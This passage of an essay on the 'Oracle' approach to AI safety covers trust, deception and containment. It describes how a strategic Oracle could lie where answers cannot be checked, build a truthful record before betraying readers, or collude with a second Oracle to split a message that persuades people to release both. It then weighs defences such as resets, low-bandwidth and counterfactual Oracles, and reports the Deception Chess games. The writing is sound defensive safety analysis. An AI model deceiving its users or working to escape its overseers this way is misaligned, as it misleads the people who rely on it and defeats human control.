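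Showing readers objections based on their estimated trust would be a poor defence if a strategic Oracle wrote the objections, because it could choose weak ones. The Oracle could also use the trust estimate to decide when to lie. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such estimates to manipulate people. A separate system would have to estimate the trust and supply the objections, and the Oracle should not see either.

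### Proofs and second opinions

Developers can also change the answers a model gives. Costello and colleagues made a model much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories by telling it to use only accurate claims, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. A proof that a computer can check offers more protection, because the software rejects an invalid proof whether the error is accidental or deliberate.

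Sarma and Hay wrote in 2017 that constructing such a proof was often harder than doing the most rigorous ordinary mathematics. People therefore used the method mostly where a mistake would do serious damage, as in computer chips and critical software. AI systems have since produced checked proofs of famous open problems, so the labour is now less of an obstacle. The bigger limitation is that people can't state most of their questions precisely enough to prove an answer. Even when they can, they have to check the proof's assumptions themselves. An Oracle could prove that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes if its steel has a certain strength, and the proof would be valid even if the builder used weaker steel.

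Readers can check almost any answer by asking a second Oracle. If two Oracles each get one yes-or-no question in 100 wrong, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on one question in 10,000. They will disagree on about two questions in 100, and the reader will have to settle those some other way. A copy of the first Oracle would add little because it would tend to repeat the same errors, just as the disciples of Goldman's guru believe whatever the guru believes. Systems from different companies should add more, but they may share some errors because they may have learned from much the same text.

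Two strategic Oracles could also work together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine developers who believe that no message of five bits, which allows 32 different answers, is long enough to be dangerous. They want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits, so they get half of the answer from each of two Oracles. Each half is harmless, but together they could form a message that persuades people to release both Oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose confirming and rewarding the first half before starting the second Oracle. This works only for questions whose parts can be confirmed separately.

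### Resetting the Oracle and limiting its answers

Sarma and Hay suggest that developers reset an Oracle after every question. Each reset erases the Oracle's memory of which answers a reader checked and prevents it from adjusting its next answer to fit an earlier lie, but the reader still trusts the Oracle afterward.

A reset Oracle may not need a memory to exploit that trust. It could follow a fixed rule, such as telling the truth unless a question is both important and impossible to check. Because it would follow the same rule after every reset, its answers would look like a patient plan to build credibility. A question might also reveal how much the reader trusts the Oracle, for example if she asks it to approve a decision without giving reasons. Resetting doesn't prevent accidental errors, and it makes the Oracle less useful because the reader has to explain the background again every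 time.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies. It therefore can't write a message persuading someone to release it. Its reward must also depend only on the current question, or it might spread a dangerous message over several answers.

Limiting the Oracle to a short list of answers doesn't stop it from choosing a false one, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments, a good record made even one-line hints more persuasive. The reader also doesn't get the Oracle's reasons, such as the bridge's March inspection, which she might have been able to check.

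This design also works badly for questions where giving an answer can make it true, as publishing a profit forecast can. Other answers are hard to score. Suppose a foundation asks which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, and funds the one the Oracle picks. It can't tell how good the choice was without something to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the foundation also pay for a second project, chosen at random, and reward the Oracle according to how much better its own pick turns out.

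### An Oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle is designed to remove an AI's incentive to mislead. Suppose an investor wants to know what a company's share price will be in three months.

1. The Oracle gives its forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random draw decides what happens next. In 1 case out of 100, say, the system hides the forecast from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
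3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the Oracle according to how close it came.
4. In the other 99 cases, the Oracle gets no reward and the system shuts it down. Only then does the investor read the forecast.

The Oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing by manipulating the investor. Since it gets no advance signal of which answers will be erased, its best policy is to forecast as accurately as it can every time.

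The scoring rule has to reward honest forecasts, and a penalty equal to the square of the error does this. Suppose the Oracle assigns equal probability to prices of 40 and 60. If it answers 50, it will be off by 10 either way and the penalty will be 100. If it answers 60, the penalty will be zero half the time and 400 the other half, an average of 200. The average penalty is lowest when it answers 50, the mean of the two prices.

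In the earlier calculation, this design reduces the gain from a lie to zero. An Oracle that optimized only for its reward would then gain nothing by exploiting its readers' trust, so a long record of correct answers would be harmless.

The design works only if nobody can manipulate the automatic scoring and training has actually given the Oracle the aim of earning this reward. The investor also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question. If the first Oracle predicted that she would, it would forecast a world in which she had read the second one's answer. The design protects only against the Oracle's own motives, not against a thief who gains control of it.

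Erasing forecasts also makes the Oracle much less useful. The investor never sees one forecast in 100. The Oracle learns only from the erased forecasts, so it would learn from about 100 of 10,000 questions. It also predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple Oracle on their 26 fictional companies, its errors fell to zero on unseen forecasts but not on published ones, because publication changed the profits.

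The biggest restriction is that something has to measure the right answer after an erasure. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they must try it in the erased cases, or the Oracle has no incentive to answer well. This restriction rules out questions that nobody can ever check, where a strategic answerer could lie with the least risk.

### Lessons from chess advisers

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* that people use chess to practise dealing with untrustworthy Oracles. A player would get advice from an AI much stronger than she is. The AI might be trained to help her win or to make her lose, and she would know only the odds of each. Developers would train both kinds of adviser on a very large number of games between AI players, and people would then take over as the players.

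Both advisers would have a difficult job. The helpful one might have to avoid the best move if it looked too strange for the player to accept. The hostile one would need to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several turns later. Giving good advice to win her trust would also be risky, because she might get far enough ahead to win without further help.

Miller and colleagues use two games to show when early good advice proves that an adviser is friendly. A player may open two doors, and the adviser suggests a door each time. For example, one door might hide $1,000, another $100 and the rest nothing. If the adviser's first suggestion leads to the $1,000, the player can trust the second, because a hostile adviser would not give away $1,000 for the chance to cheat her out of $100.

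Now suppose one of the other doors hides a trap that costs her $10,000 if she opens it second. A hostile adviser would give up $1,000 to lead her there, so it would make the same first suggestion as a friendly one. She couldn't tell from getting the $1,000 which kind of adviser she had.

By this reasoning, a record of correct answers is good evidence of honesty only if a dishonest answerer would have lost more by giving them than it could gain from a later lie. An Oracle usually loses little by answering correctly, so most records aren't good evidence of honesty. A reader can still limit the harm from a misleading answer by making less depend on any one answer she can't check. A city could build a short stretch of sea wall before committing to the rest, though some decisions can't easily be split into stages.

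A few volunteers later tried a version of the chess experiment with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes a 2023 game in which a player faced a chess program with help from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted him to lose. He won, but he was 70% sure that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser.

That deceiver had planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray the player later. The player quickly came to trust the deceiver, and at one point chose a move that the deceiver had mentioned in passing instead of one that the other two advisers had recommended. But the chess program played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. The deceiver also invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, to stop the player from making what looked like the best move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie saved the player from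 a serious blunder that the honest adviser had supported.

The player said he had concentrated on judging the moves and hadn't tried to test the advisers. He avoided positions that looked risky even when the advisers strongly recommended them, and took it as a good sign when all three agreed. This worked even though he was wrong about whom to trust. That suggests a reader who can judge an answer on its merits doesn't need to know whether its source is honest. However, he was only moderately weaker than his advisers and could recognise many good moves he wouldn't have found himself.

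A second game went worse for the player, a beginner who was short of time and whose advisers could explain their ideas only in general terms. He captured a rook on one deceiver's advice, although the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible mistake, and he lost. Afterwards he said he was sure this deceiver had been lying. The organiser ran only these two games, so they are anecdotes more than evidence, but the beginner's position is closer to that of someone questioning an Oracle that knows far more than she does.
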